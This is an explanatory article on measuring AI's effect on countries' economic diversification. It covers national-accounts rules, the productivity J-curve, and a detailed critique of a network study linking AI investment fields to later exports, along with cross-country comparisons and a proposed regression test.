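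Data on services are much coarser than data on goods, though AI might change services more. The standard classification for the balance of payments has 12 main categories, and one of them, "other business services", includes both call centers and scientific research. A country that moved from running call centers to running drug trials for foreign companies would have diversified a great deal, but at this level its exports would stay in one category. Services count as exports of the country where the seller is resident, so if an American company sells AI subscriptions through an Irish subsidiary, Ireland's exports rise.

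National accounts by industry include domestic sales, which export data miss. But statisticians usually assign a business to an industry by its main activity, so a carmaker that starts selling mapping software may remain part of the car industry for years. New products also enter the accounts slowly. BEA's major revision in September 2023 used an economic census from 2017.

### Why AI has no sector of its own

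Industry codes sort businesses by what they produce, but AI is mostly something that businesses use to produce other things. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is still classified as a hospital. *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, 2025), a volume from the American Enterprise Institute, describes AI as "neither a well-defined scientific field nor a distinct industry". Product codes don't help either, since the version of the UN's Central Product Classification that statisticians reviewed for the new accounting rules does not mention AI.

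Two BEA officials, Vipin Arora and David Wasshausen, give examples of how GDP records AI. In one, a telephone company wants a customer-service AI program worth 100 dollars. If it buys the program from a software firm, the 100 dollars of value added goes to the software industry and its suppliers. If its own staff research and write the program, the value added goes to the telecommunications industry. In both cases investment and GDP rise by 100 dollars, and nobody can separate the AI from the rest of the software.

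In another of their examples, a software firm pays 25 dollars for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for 100 dollars. The 25 dollars counts as a running cost, and would also be an import if the generator came from abroad. Any gain from the time the firm saves is included in its profits, along with the effects of everything else that influences them.

AI inside a physical product is even harder to find. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, gives the example of a farmer who buys a self-driving tractor. The accounts record the purchase of a tractor and count the AI as part of its quality. The AI itself remains an asset of the firm that made or owns it. If the tractor were exported, customs officers would also record it as a tractor.

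Trade data can hide AI's contribution to diversification or make it look like something else. If AI lets a tractor maker sell more tractors, the country's tractor exports grow, but nothing in the data connects that growth to AI. If AI lets the same firm start making harvesting robots, the country may well gain a new export, which will appear in the data without any indication of whether AI was the reason.

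### The productivity J-curve

Even good data on industries can be misleading for years because of an effect that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021 and called the productivity J-curve. To get much out of a new general-purpose technology, companies have to train staff, redesign jobs and reorganize their work. This creates lasting assets known as intangible capital. Official statistics count the wages of the people who create these assets but mostly don't count the assets as investment.

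Suppose a company uses 100 million dollars of labor and equipment a year to make goods worth 100 million. For two years it uses a tenth of these resources to reorganize itself around AI, so each year it makes goods worth 90 million and builds intangible capital worth 10 million. In the third year all of the labor and equipment goes back to making goods, and the new way of working adds 5 million to output.

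| Millions of dollars a year | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| Intangible capital built (uncounted) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Labor and equipment used | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of intangible capital used (uncounted) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Measured productivity** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **1.05** |
| **Productivity with everything counted** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

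Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by almost 17 percent, although the company is equally efficient throughout. The statistics first leave out something the company produces, and later something it uses. If AI also made the company more efficient, that gain would add to measured productivity.

Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026 that the period of understatement for other technologies could last well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10 percent. US labor productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because AI investment was still small at the time, and thinks it's too early to say where the economy is on the curve.

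The J-curve explains how AI could be paying off while productivity looks weak. But productivity looks just as weak when companies waste their money on AI, so the J-curve can also be used to excuse bad investments. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure the intangible capital directly or wait to see whether productivity rises.

The same delay could distort studies of exports. A company may put off new products while its best engineers spend three years reorganizing it. A study that measures new exports three years after an investment could then find a negative effect, while one that measures them after ten years could find a positive effect.

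### Linking the two sides

The series on AI investment are short. Quid's figures start in 2013, or in 2015 according to the appendix of the same Stanford report. Even with the 2013 start, a study of five-year changes in exports has only two windows that don't overlap, 2013 to 2018 and 2018 to 2023. Overlapping windows provide more observations, but they share most of their years, so they add much less information than the same number of separate windows would.

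Few countries have much AI investment to study. In 2025, all countries other than the United States together attracted 58.8 billion dollars, while OpenAI raised 40 billion in a single funding round. In countries with little investment, one small deal can change the country's apparent specialization in AI. Studies may cover 80 or more countries, but that number makes the evidence seem stronger than it is.

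AI investment also depends on investor sentiment. Worldwide private investment in AI fell from about 145 billion dollars in 2021 to 104 billion in 2023, then more than tripled by 2025. If a country's AI investment drops because investors everywhere have become cautious, the drop is little evidence about the country's own abilities.

The mix of projects counted as "AI investment" also changed after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Generative AI companies raised $170.9 billion in 2025, about half of all private AI investment. The category that covers AI models, infrastructure, research and governance received $143.2 billion, compared with $7.8 billion for robotics, the field that Mishra and colleagues link to machinery exports. Research based on data from the 2010s mostly covers the earlier mix, so a finding that investment in robots came before machinery exports is weak evidence of what a country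 gains from funding a chatbot company.

The question can still be answered, but these flaws affect the results in different ways. Random errors in the investment figures usually make a real link look weaker than it is. But three sources of error are not random: missing public money, investment credited to the wrong country because of a company's headquarters, and the growing use of the word "AI". They depend on a country's income, political system and links to US investors, which may also affect its exports, so they could create a link where none exists.

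### What statistical offices are changing

In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies. Klyuev and Tebrake's *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy* notes that today's AI tools did not exist at the time of the last overhaul, in 2008. The new system lists AI separately within computer software, so that countries can report how much of their software investment is AI. Data and databases will form their own category, according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. Statisticians will value AI and data at market prices when companies buy them, and at the cost of production when companies make their own.

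The new rules also have to stop countries from counting the same spending twice. Suppose a company spends $6 million programming an AI system and $4 million on the data to train it. The working group recommended leaving training data out of the value of AI that companies build for themselves, so the company would record $6 million of AI and $4 million of data. If it sold the system for $10 million, the buyer might record the full $10 million as AI. Two countries with identical systems could therefore report different amounts of AI investment, depending on whether their companies build the systems or buy them.

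How a company pays for AI also affects whether the purchase counts as investment. One large payment for a license lasting several years usually does, while regular payments without a long-term contract count as spending on a service, even if they buy the same AI.

The accounting rules have changed faster than the figures. The IMF lists experiments with valuing AI software as a high-priority next step. Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States have made early estimates for data, with broadly similar results, according to the UN Statistics Division, but statistical offices have struggled to find sources and to separate data from software and research. Canada has worked on the problem since 2019, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025), an abstract for the ISI World Statistics Congress.

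The US national accounts still had no line for AI in July 2026, according to Soto and colleagues, though the Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI, and official surveys have identified AI research spending separately since 2019. According to Nancy Potok's chapter in the American Enterprise Institute volume, US statistical agencies have lost staff and contracts since January 2025, and these losses could slow new measures.

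The new entry for AI will capture more of countries' investment in AI, but it won't solve the problem of sectors. A self-driving tractor will still count as a tractor, and a monthly AI subscription as a running cost.

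## The network study that links AI investment to later exports

Statistical offices have no sector for AI, but startup databases sort AI companies by field, so researchers can compare a country's AI funding with its exports. Mishra and colleagues did this in a 2021 preprint and a revised 2023 article in Scientific Reports. For each pair of AI field and export type, they asked whether countries that specialize in the AI field also specialize in the export in later years more often than chance would explain.

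The investment figures cover 80 countries between 2010 and 2020. They come from Crunchbase, Capital IQ and Quid, so they have the same gaps as other startup-funding data. Quid sorts AI companies into 49 fields, which Mishra and colleagues reduced by hand to 29, such as agricultural technology, image recognition, and drones and satellites. The export data cover 35 groups of goods, from UN trade data, and 12 kinds of services, from the IMF. These groups are so broad that a country moving from farm machines to machine tools does not count as entering a new sector, because both are "machinery".

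In 2019 and 2020, North America received 58 percent of the world's AI investment and China about 20 percent, while Latin America received 0.5 percent and Sub-Saharan Africa 0.2 percent. Only developed countries had investment in all 29 fields.

Mishra and colleagues then converted all these amounts to yes-or-no values. They counted a country as specialized in an AI field, a good or a service if its revealed comparative advantage (RCA) there was above 1, so an RCA of 1.1 and an RCA of 50 counted the same.

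### How a pair gets its score

The score for a pair is an entry in what Mishra and colleagues call the assist matrix. They adapted it from earlier work, including *Unfolding the innovation system for the development of countries*, in which Pugliese, Cimini and colleagues (2017) connected scientific papers, patents and exports. The formula is

B = (1 ÷ u) × sum over countries of [M(t) × M(t+Δ) ÷ d]

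M(t) is 1 if a country specializes in the AI field in year t, and 0 if it doesn't. M(t+Δ) is 1 if the country specializes in the export Δ years later, and 0 if it doesn't. The field's ubiquity, u, is the number of countries that specialize in it in year t. The country's diversification, d, is the number of exports it specializes in Δ years later.

Suppose two countries, A and B, specialize in robotics AI in 2012. Five years later A specializes in machinery and food, and B only in machinery.

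| | Robotics AI, 2012 | Machinery, 2017 | Food, 2017 | Exports in 2017 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Country B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two countries specialize in robotics AI, so u is 2. The score from robotics AI to machinery is ½ × (½ + 1) = 0.75, and the score to food is ½ × (½ + 0) = 0.25.

The scores are probabilities. If we randomly pick a country that specializes in robotics AI, then randomly pick one of its exports, the chance of picking machinery is 0.75. Dividing by d gives less weight to countries that export almost everything, because they are likely to export machinery anyway.

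If country B had exported machinery since 1990, the score would still be 0.75, because the formula doesn't use exports from 2012. It would also be 0.75 if both countries had specialized in machinery all along and robotics AI had changed nothing. Mishra and colleagues write that countries that invest in a field "subsequently gain specialization" in the linked exports, but the score shows only that the countries have the specialization later.

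This matters because exports change slowly. *Product Progression* (Albora, Pietronero and colleagues, 2021) tracked about 5,000 goods in 169 countries. A country that specialized in a good in 1996 had about a 64 percent chance of still doing so five years later, while a country that didn't had about a 5 percent chance of having started. Countries specialize in about a tenth of all goods, so these figures imply that about 60 percent of a country's specializations are ones it already had five years before. The share is probably higher for groups as broad as "machinery".

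Researchers could make the score measure entry with a small change, counting only countries that did not specialize in the export in the first year, much as Hidalgo and colleagues did for the product space. Mishra and colleagues label exports as "classic", "emerging", "disappearing" or "absent" by comparing a country's average RCA in 2010–14 with its average in 2017–19. But they apply these labels after building the network, when they discuss individual countries.

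### What would happen by chance

Nearly every AI field has a score above zero with nearly every export, and some exports score high only because many countries specialize in them. To filter these out, Mishra and colleagues compare each score with those from a null model, in which a country's AI specializations are unrelated to its exports.

Their null model, the Bipartite Configuration Model, gives each country a number η, which is higher for countries with many specializations, and each sector a number θ, which is higher for sectors in which many countries specialize. The probability that a country specializes in a sector is then

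p = ηθ ÷ (1 + ηθ)

If θ is 0.5, a country with an η of 2 has a 50 percent chance of specializing in the sector, and a country with an η of 0.5 has a 20 percent chance. The method chooses η and θ so that, on average, every country has its real number of specializations and every sector has its real number of countries. It then draws many random tables with these probabilities and calculates the assist matrix for each one. A real score passes the 5 percent threshold if it is higher than 95 percent of the random ones.

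A passing score shows that the AI field and the export are linked, but income could explain the link. Suppose 40 of 80 countries are rich. Twenty countries specialize in an AI field, 18 of them rich, and 40 specialize in machinery, 35 of them rich. Suppose also that the two specializations are unrelated among rich countries and among poor ones. We would then expect 18 × 35/40 + 2 × 5/40 = 16 countries to have both. If income made no difference, we would expect 20 × 40/80 = 10, and 16 or more would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries. The pair would therefore usually pass, even though investing in the AI field does nothing for machinery at any level of income.

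The null model accounts for some of the effect of income, since richer countries often have more specializations and the model keeps that number the same on average, but it doesn't account for which things rich countries specialize in. Mishra and colleagues have no other control for income, and none for education, country size or trade agreements.

Geography can have the same effect. Li and Neffke (2022), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, point out that ski resorts and hydroelectric plants often occur in the same regions, though no company specializes in both. Both suit mountainous terrain, but running one doesn't teach people to run the other. Such accidental pairs are more common when researchers study regions or whole countries instead of single companies.

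The results also depend on the null model. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, compared four null models, including this one, the Bipartite Configuration Model, on data about genes, trade and recipes. The Bipartite Configuration Model lets the number of specializations vary from one random table to the next, while the strictest of the four fixes it exactly. Different links passed under different models, and the size of the difference depended on the data.

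### The links

Some of the links that pass are unsurprising. Mishra and colleagues find that investment in robotic automation goes with later specialization in machinery and metal products. Investment in agricultural technology is linked to agrochemicals, food processing and fruit, and investment in energy-related AI is linked to ships, petrochemicals and electronics.

Other links are hard to explain. Agricultural technology is also linked to insurance services, and drones and satellites are linked to coal and oil. In the 2021 preprint, Mishra and colleagues also list links from gaming to fish and seafood, and from drones to tobacco. They acknowledge in the 2023 article that some links are subtle and that interpreting them requires knowledge of the industry and the country.

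It's easy to think of an explanation for almost any link. For example, drones can inspect pipelines and photograph tobacco fields. But countries have coal and oil because of their geology, which drone startups can't change. A fairer test would be to have experts predict the links before seeing the results, then check whether the pairs they predicted passed more often than the others.

Even the link to machinery is less clear than it looks, because Mishra and colleagues use "robotic automation" and "robotic process automation" interchangeably. Robotic process automation usually means software that does clerical work, such as copying figures from invoices into a database. If much of the investment went into such software, the link to machinery is as hard to explain as the link from drones to tobacco.

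### How many links would pass by accident

With 29 AI fields and 47 exports, there are 1,363 possible links. If none were real, about 5 percent, or 68, would still pass the test in any one pair of years. Mishra and colleagues repeat the test for every pair of years in their data and keep a link if it passes at least once.

This rule adds many accidental links. Over ten independent pairs of years, a link that reflects no real relationship would have a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of passing at least once, which would put about 547 accidental links in the network. The actual number of pairs is larger. Data from 2010 to 2020 would give 55 pairs in which the exports come after the investment, or 45 if the last usable year is 2019. If those pairs were all independent, between 1,230 and 1,280 of the 1,363 links would pass by accident.

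The real number is lower because the pairs of years overlap. The pairs 2012–2016 and 2012–2017 use the same investment data and nearly the same exports, so a link that passes by accident in one will usually pass in the other. If all the pairs were copies of one another, only 68 links would pass by accident, so the real number is somewhere between 68 and about 1,280. Unsteady AI investment raises it, because each funding round that changes a country's specializations creates another opportunity for a link to pass by accident.

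Mishra and colleagues also drew networks of links from one AI field to another. When they used all the time delays, the network was dense, which they took as a sign that most AI fields have strong connections to one another. When they used only investments made in the same year, it was sparse. Real connections that take time to appear could explain the difference. But the dense network also uses many more pairs of years, so it would be denser even if the AI fields were unrelated.

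A fair test would compare the number of links that passed with the number expected by chance. Pugliese and colleagues did this in their study of science, patents and exports. They used a 1 percent threshold, calculated the share of links that passed for each pair of years, and averaged these shares. If there were no real links, the average would be about 1 percent. For most combinations it was well above that, even with long delays, so the method can detect real patterns.

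The method doesn't always find many links. In *The trickle down from environmental innovation to productive complexity*, de Cunzo, Petri and colleagues (2022) applied it to green technology patents and exports. With 8 groups of technologies and 97 groups of products, there were 776 possible links. They found 46 at the same 5 percent threshold, where chance alone would produce about 39. They interpreted the pattern of links, including many to minerals and metals, but a count so close to 39 is weak evidence that the links as a group are real.

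### Why Mishra and colleagues accept false positives

Mishra and colleagues know that some of their links may be false. They call the 5 percent threshold arbitrary but defend it because a stricter one would discard real links. They add that the literature offers "no agreed solution" and that a different threshold would not change how the links rank by strength of evidence. They also regard AI's connections to many export sectors as a finding in itself, which a stricter threshold would hide.

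The worry about losing real links has some merit. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,363 links, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to about 0.00004, and with only 80 countries, many real links would not meet it.

The false discovery rate procedure, a milder remedy that has been available for decades, limits the expected share of false links among those that pass. The researcher ranks the links from lowest to highest p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a score at least as high. Link number k passes if its p-value is at most k × 0.05 ÷ 1,363, and so does every link ranked before it. For 200 links to pass, the 200th would need a p-value of about 0.007 or less, and on average no more than about 10 of the 200 would be false. *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*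 (2016), which Mishra and colleagues cite for their null model, uses this procedure and warns that the Bonferroni correction can be too strict for social and economic data.

Mishra and colleagues answer that either correction roughly amounts to choosing a lower threshold. That is true, but the false discovery rate procedure uses the data to set that threshold and gives the reader a rough idea of how many links to distrust. They also cite *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (2021), which shows that the correction reduces the number of links by a similar proportion under different null models. This suggests that the correction won't change which null model produces the most links, but it isn't evidence that the links found without correction are real.

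Their defense covers the 5 percent threshold but not the rule that one pass is enough. That rule also undermines the finding about how many sectors AI connects with, because adding more years of data would add links even if AI had no effect on exports. The main diagram helps by drawing a link thicker the more often it passed, since a link that passed 40 times deserves more trust than one that passed once. But the text discusses individual links without giving these counts, and 40 passes in overlapping years are not 40 independent confirmations.

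### Only one direction

Every arrow in the network runs from an AI field to an export or to another AI field. Mishra and colleagues say the direction of the links between AI fields gives "a taste of causal links". The direction of the links to exports means less, because they calculated no links from exports to AI.

Suppose that countries A and B both specialize in machinery in 2012 and 2017, and that robotics is each country's only AI specialization in 2017. The score from machinery in 2012 to robotics AI in 2017 is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, higher than the 0.75 from robotics AI to machinery. Long-standing specializations like these will often produce links in both directions.

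Pugliese and colleagues measured the links between science, technology and exports in every direction. A country's patents were the best predictor of both its later science and its later exports, but its scientific strengths gave no information about its later patents. They would have missed this if they had tested only the order people often assume, from science to technology to products. They declined to interpret the result causally, partly because anyone can read a scientific paper, so its benefits may appear in another country's patents.

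The time scale is also a concern. In their data, the connection from patents to exports was strongest after about 20 years. Mishra and colleagues have at most 11 years of investment data, and they pool delays of one to ten years. A link that appears after one year is unlikely to reflect a new industry that AI investment created, since building factories and finding customers takes longer than that.

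### Small sums and private data

The yes-or-no coding makes the network sensitive to single deals. In the preprint, Italy has an RCA of 52.1 in image recognition, so the field's share of Italian AI investment was 52 times its share worldwide. Since the Italian share can't exceed 100 percent, the worldwide share must have been below 2 percent. In a field that small, a few Italian startups could account for Italy's high RCA.

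Such a country has the same influence on the network as one with billions of dollars invested. In the robotics AI example, country B contributes 0.5 of the 0.75 score for machinery, but its entire robotics sector could be one startup with 2 million dollars. A single deal can also remove a specialization. Suppose financial technology receives 10 percent of AI investment worldwide, and a country's only AI investment is 10 million dollars in that field, which gives it an RCA of 10 there. If a local image-recognition company then raises 190 million, the RCA in financial technology falls to 0.5, though the money in it hasn't changed. Mishra and colleagues accept that small sums can have this much influence, because the measure shows what a country concentrates on regardless of its size.

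Outsiders can't easily check how much this matters. The preprint describes the AI investment data as open, but the 2023 article says they contain sensitive information and are available only on reasonable request. Anyone with the data could run simple tests, such as dropping every country with less than $50 million of AI investment or requiring a link to pass in most pairs of years.

### Advice for Italy, Mexico, India and Nigeria

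Mishra and colleagues use the network to advise four countries. For each export, they calculate a density score, the share of the export's links to AI that come from fields in which the country already specializes:

D = (sum of B over the AI fields in which the country specializes) ÷ (sum of B over all AI fields)

Suppose three AI fields are linked to metal products, with scores of 0.06 for robotics, 0.03 for image recognition and 0.01 for retail. A country that specializes in image recognition and retail has a density of (0.03 + 0.01) ÷ 0.10 = 0.4 for metal products. Mishra and colleagues rank exports by density and treat the top ones as the exports that the country's AI investment supports best.

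The study suggests that Italy use its strength in image recognition to stay competitive in metal products and boilers, and its AI for retail and online shopping to stay competitive in textiles. Mexico could use financial technology to support travel services and regain a specialization in fish and seafood. India could use agricultural technology to find new niches in food processing, milk and cheese. For Nigeria, where AI investment leans toward personal finance and business management, the study suggests tourism, fish and seafood, processed minerals and animal fibers.

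Much of this advice concerns products the countries already export. Italian textiles were world-famous long before anyone invested in AI, so even if the advice is good, following it would not diversify Italy's economy into new exports.

The density score also ignores most of what determines whether a country can enter an export. It uses the country's AI fields but not its existing exports, wages, ports or fishing grounds. Both Mexico and Nigeria have links from financial technology to fish and seafood, and a landlocked country with the same AI investments would get the same recommendation. Any false link carries over into the recommendations.

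Mishra and Zaccaria made more definite claims in a World Bank blog post for policymakers. They wrote that Mexico could strengthen its metal products by investing in robot automation, and that AI for agriculture could raise the productivity of India's farmers. The study has no data on farmers' productivity, and its evidence on metal products is that countries that specialize in robot automation often specialize in metal products too. Mexico might gain from such an investment, but the network can't show that the gain would be larger than from a road, a trade agreement or imported robots.

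### Whether networks like this can forecast

Mishra and colleagues describe the density score as a measure of how feasible a new export is. They could have checked this by building the network from the early years and testing it on the later ones, but they used all the years to find the links. Others have run such tests on similar networks that link goods to other goods, with discouraging results.

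In *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning* (2021), Tacchella, Zaccaria (who also co-wrote the AI study) and colleagues used the same density formula to forecast which goods countries would start to export. They left out 13 countries at a time, built the networks from the rest, and forecast the exports of those 13. A good counted as new if its RCA rose from below 0.25 to at least 1 within five years.

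The benchmark was a simple forecast that uses no network. It ranks goods by a country's current RCA, so it rates the country as more likely to enter a good with an RCA of 0.2 than one with an RCA of 0. Among each method's 1,000 most confident forecasts, the benchmark was right more than twice as often as the networks. On this test, the networks were only slightly better than a network with random links.

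A random network predicts surprisingly well because countries that already export many goods are the most likely to add more, and the density formula gives them higher scores whatever the links are. The same could happen with AI. A country that specializes in 15 of the 29 AI fields would have an average density of about 0.5 even with random links. If such countries then entered more new exports, the network would seem to have predicted it.

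Tacchella and colleagues also judged the forecasts country by country, which removes the advantage of diversified countries, and one result was more favorable. One of the networks did better than the simple forecast on the ten most likely new goods for each country. That network is the most similar to the assist matrix, since both give less weight to countries with many specializations. The product space of Hidalgo and colleagues did no better than the simple forecast.

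These tests don't settle whether the AI network can forecast. Tacchella and colleagues used unfiltered networks of about 5,000 goods, so they had to estimate millions of links from data on 169 countries, and much of what they measured was noise. The AI network has only 1,363 possible links, so noise is much less of a problem. But its export groups are so broad that few countries enter a new one in any five-year period, which leaves few entries to check forecasts against.

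Better methods help, but new exports remain hard to predict. Albora and colleagues trained several machine-learning programs on exports up to 2013 and used them to forecast 2018 exports. The best program listed ten new goods for each country and averaged 0.58 correct predictions per list, compared with 0.39 for the simple forecast based on current RCA. It had some striking successes, such as giving Bhutan a high chance of exporting electrical transformers years before the country did so. Still, a government that followed such a list would usually find that none of the ten goods had become a specialization within five years.

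Li and Neffke found a similar gap within the United States. They tested tens of thousands of measures of relatedness on the industries of 927 cities. Between 10 and 20 percent did no better than random measures. The rest were much better at predicting where industries are located than where they will grow. The assist matrix also records which exports countries already have, so it may describe current exports well but forecast new ones poorly.

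Researchers could test the AI network with a fairly simple forecast. They could build the links from data up to 2015, use them to forecast which new products each country would export by 2020, and compare the results with a forecast based on existing exports and income. If the AI data improved the forecast, investment would predict diversification, whether or not it caused it. A regression across countries can test whether total AI investment also predicts diversification, controlling for income and other influences.

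## Comparisons across countries

Ghazy (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Economic Diversification*, compared 47 countries at a single date and found that those with higher AI scores tended to have more diversified economies. The AI scores come from the Global AI Index. The diversification scores come from the Economic Diversification Index, published by the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, which combines measures of output, trade and government revenue. The link was positive and statistically significant for the diversification index as a whole and for its output and trade parts.

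Neither index is quite the right measure for testing the claim about AI investment. The Economic Diversification Index measures how diversified an economy is at a given time and doesn't count entries into new activities, so a country that has made the same wide range of goods since 1980 can score as well as one that entered ten new industries last year.

The Global AI Index covers much more than investment. It condenses 143 indicators into seven: talent, infrastructure, operating environment (regulation and public opinion), research, development, government strategy, and commercial activity, which includes private investment (Ojeda-Castro, Ojeda-Millán and colleagues, 2025, *Global drivers of artificial intelligence development*). Ghazy advises governments that want more diversified trade and output to concentrate on AI talent, the operating environment, and research and development. So even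 at face value, the result is more about a country's general strength in AI than about the money it invests.

### What one date can't show

Figures from one date can't show whether AI strength helped countries diversify or whether diversified economies built up more AI.

The history of the rankings favors the second explanation, at least for the leaders. Prasad, Subramani and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Economic Diversification Index 2026* that the top quarter of their ranking has hardly changed over time, and that the United States, China and Germany have held the top three places since 2012. Most AI funding came later, and money invested in AI startups years afterwards can't have caused Germany's wide range of exports.

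Income could also produce the result. If income had a correlation of 0.8 with countries' AI scores and 0.7 with their diversification scores, and nothing else connected the two, the scores would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with each other. With 47 countries, any correlation above about 0.29 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so a researcher would find a strong link even though AI had no effect on diversification. A regression can control for income, but with 47 countries it can support only a few controls.

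The two indices also draw on some of the same national strengths. The infrastructure part of the Global AI Index ranges from electricity and internet access to supercomputers. Reliable electricity helps a country run data centers, but also make steel, cloth and medicines. Aboud (2026) found a strong correlation between the Economic Diversification Index and the economic complexity index, both worldwide and within Egypt, so the diversification score also partly reflects general productive ability. Prasad and colleagues also publish EDI+, a version of their index that adds indicators of digital trade. A link between AI scores and EDI+ would be even harder to interpret, because a strong digital sector would raise both.

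The Economic Diversification Index covers 117 countries from 2000 to 2024, so researchers could study changes over time. They could take countries' AI scores from 2019, when the Global AI Index began, and check whether high scorers diversified more over the next five years than other countries with similar incomes and diversification at the start. Five years is a short period, and this one includes a pandemic, but the test would at least measure AI scores before the diversification they might predict.

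### From existing exports to AI hardware

Trade data go back further than AI scores. In *Mapping AI Economic Complexity*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used exports from 2007 to 2023 to study 103 AI-enabling goods, products such as chips and servers that the World Trade Organization lists as supporting AI. They asked whether countries whose existing exports were related to these goods later exported more of them.

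Moon and colleagues scored each AI-enabling good that a country did not yet specialize in. The score is the good's relatedness to everything the country did specialize in, multiplied by the good's complexity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For South Korea in 2023, the highest-scoring good was optical equipment for inspecting semiconductors, at 0.257 × 0.825 = 0.21. For Vietnam, it was memory chips, at 0.163 × 0.756 = 0.12. A country's potential is the average of its scores.

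They then compared each country's average for 2007–2011 with its average for 2019–2023, controlling for its income, its economic complexity and its starting level. The regressions cover 141 economies:

| Change between the two periods | Coefficient on initial potential | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabling goods as a share of exports | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| Number of AI-enabling goods with specialization | 16.5 | 10.9 | 0.13 |
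| Complexity score for AI-enabling exports | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

The first row means that if one country's potential was 0.1 higher than another's, the share of AI-enabling goods in its exports rose by about 1.6 percentage points more. This result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the three outcomes tested. The estimate in the second row is less certain. The same difference in potential is associated with about 1.6 more specializations, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.8, so the data are compatible with either no effect on entry or a fairly large one.

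The two outcomes can differ because a country that already exports chips can sell many more of them without entering anything new. World exports of the 103 goods grew from 1.52 trillion dollars in 2007 to 2.82 trillion in 2023, so existing exporters had a growing market to sell into. Conversely, the United States specialized in 53 of the goods in 2023, although the whole group made up a smaller share of its exports than of the world's. The number of specializations is the more relevant outcome for diversification, and the evidence for an effect on it is weak.

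Governments hope that AI will lead to new exports in other sectors, but Moon and colleagues found that existing strengths in other sectors are associated with later growth in AI hardware. If that pattern also holds for AI investment, countries with suitable industries would attract the money, and researchers comparing countries later might credit AI with industries that existed before the investment.

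Their study doesn't measure AI investment, however, and many of the 103 goods have other uses. For example, a processor exported in 2008 was almost certainly not used to run a neural network. The finding may mostly be about electronics and precision machinery, which AI now needs.

Moon and colleagues also mapped how the 103 AI-enabling goods relate to one another. The goods fall into 27 of the map's 71 clusters, so countries could move into AI hardware from many different industries. The map does not show whether countries also move from AI hardware into those industries. Researchers could test this with the same trade data by checking whether countries that specialized early in AI-enabling goods later entered more of the other 5,000 or so products than similar countries did.

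### What makes a country ready for AI

In the World Bank working paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) also uses countries' existing economies to explain their AI preparedness. Mandon compared the IMF's AI Preparedness Index for 2023 with countries' economic complexity in 2021 and 2022, measured from both exports and research papers. Across 125 countries, complexity accounted for 79 percent of the variation in preparedness.

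Measuring complexity a year or two earlier doesn't show which came first, since both traits take decades to change. In a more telling second exercise, Mandon looked for predictors of AI preparedness among 67 historical, political and economic indicators. Countries that had higher life expectancy, more higher education and larger economies in 1960 tend to be better prepared for AI today, and countries with frequent coups and revolutions tend to be worse prepared. AI can't have caused the conditions of 1960, but good schools and stable politics could well have helped the same countries develop a wide range of exports. AI and diversification would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

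Complexity is less closely related to AI preparedness among middle-income countries. When Mandon weighted countries by population, complexity accounted for 70 percent of the variation in preparedness worldwide but only 45 percent among 69 middle-income countries. Kazakhstan exports mainly oil, gas and minerals and ranks 76th of 133 countries on export complexity, but it is much better prepared for AI than its complexity suggests. Brazil, Mexico and Türkiye are less prepared than their complexity suggests.

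These exceptions could help test whether preparing for AI leads to diversification. If it does, Kazakhstan and other unusually well-prepared countries should start exporting more new products over the next decade than less prepared countries with equally complex economies. If the link comes only from history and income, there should be little difference.

Research on what attracts AI investment also suggests that it goes to countries with existing strengths, though the evidence is thin. Ojeda-Castro and colleagues applied a statistical model to the Global AI Index scores of 62 countries. Talent was linked to innovation, with a coefficient of 0.64, and innovation to investment, with a coefficient of 0.86. They interpret the second link as innovation driving investment, but they assumed that direction in their model and used data from a single date, so investment could equally drive innovation.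 The coefficient may also depend heavily on the United States and China, which lead the world in research and development and score 100 and 44 for commercial activity, compared with 15 for Canada and 8 for Germany. Rahman, Golder and Ghosh (2024), in *Corporate investment in artificial intelligence*, considered a country's GDP and its exports of information and communications technology as possible drivers of corporate AI investment. If those exports do attract investment, some of the money goes to countries that already have the industries it is supposed to create.

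### A regression that would test prediction

To find out whether AI investment predicts diversification, researchers would need to follow many countries and products over time. For every product that a country doesn't yet specialize in, they would record whether it enters within five years, by the same rule that Hidalgo and colleagues used (a rise in RCA from below 0.5 to above 1). The regression would then be:

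entry = a × (AI investment) + b × (relatedness) + c × (AI investment × relatedness) + income and size + country effects + product effects + error

Everything on the right would come from the start of the five years, so that nothing in the forecast depends on later events. Each term has a job:

- **AI investment.** The coefficient a is the answer to the main question. Suppose a country doesn't specialize in 4,500 products and has a 5 percent chance of entering each one. It would enter 225 of them. If a higher level of AI investment went with a 6 percent chance, it would enter 270.
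- **Relatedness.** This is the benchmark that AI investment has to beat.
- **The two multiplied together.** If AI lets firms learn distant fields more easily, relatedness should matter less where AI investment is high, and c should be negative.
- **Income and size.** Income needs a curve, not a straight line.
- **Country effects.** These remove everything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography. The regression no longer asks whether Germany enters more products than Ghana, but whether Germany enters more of them after years in which its AI investment was unusually high.
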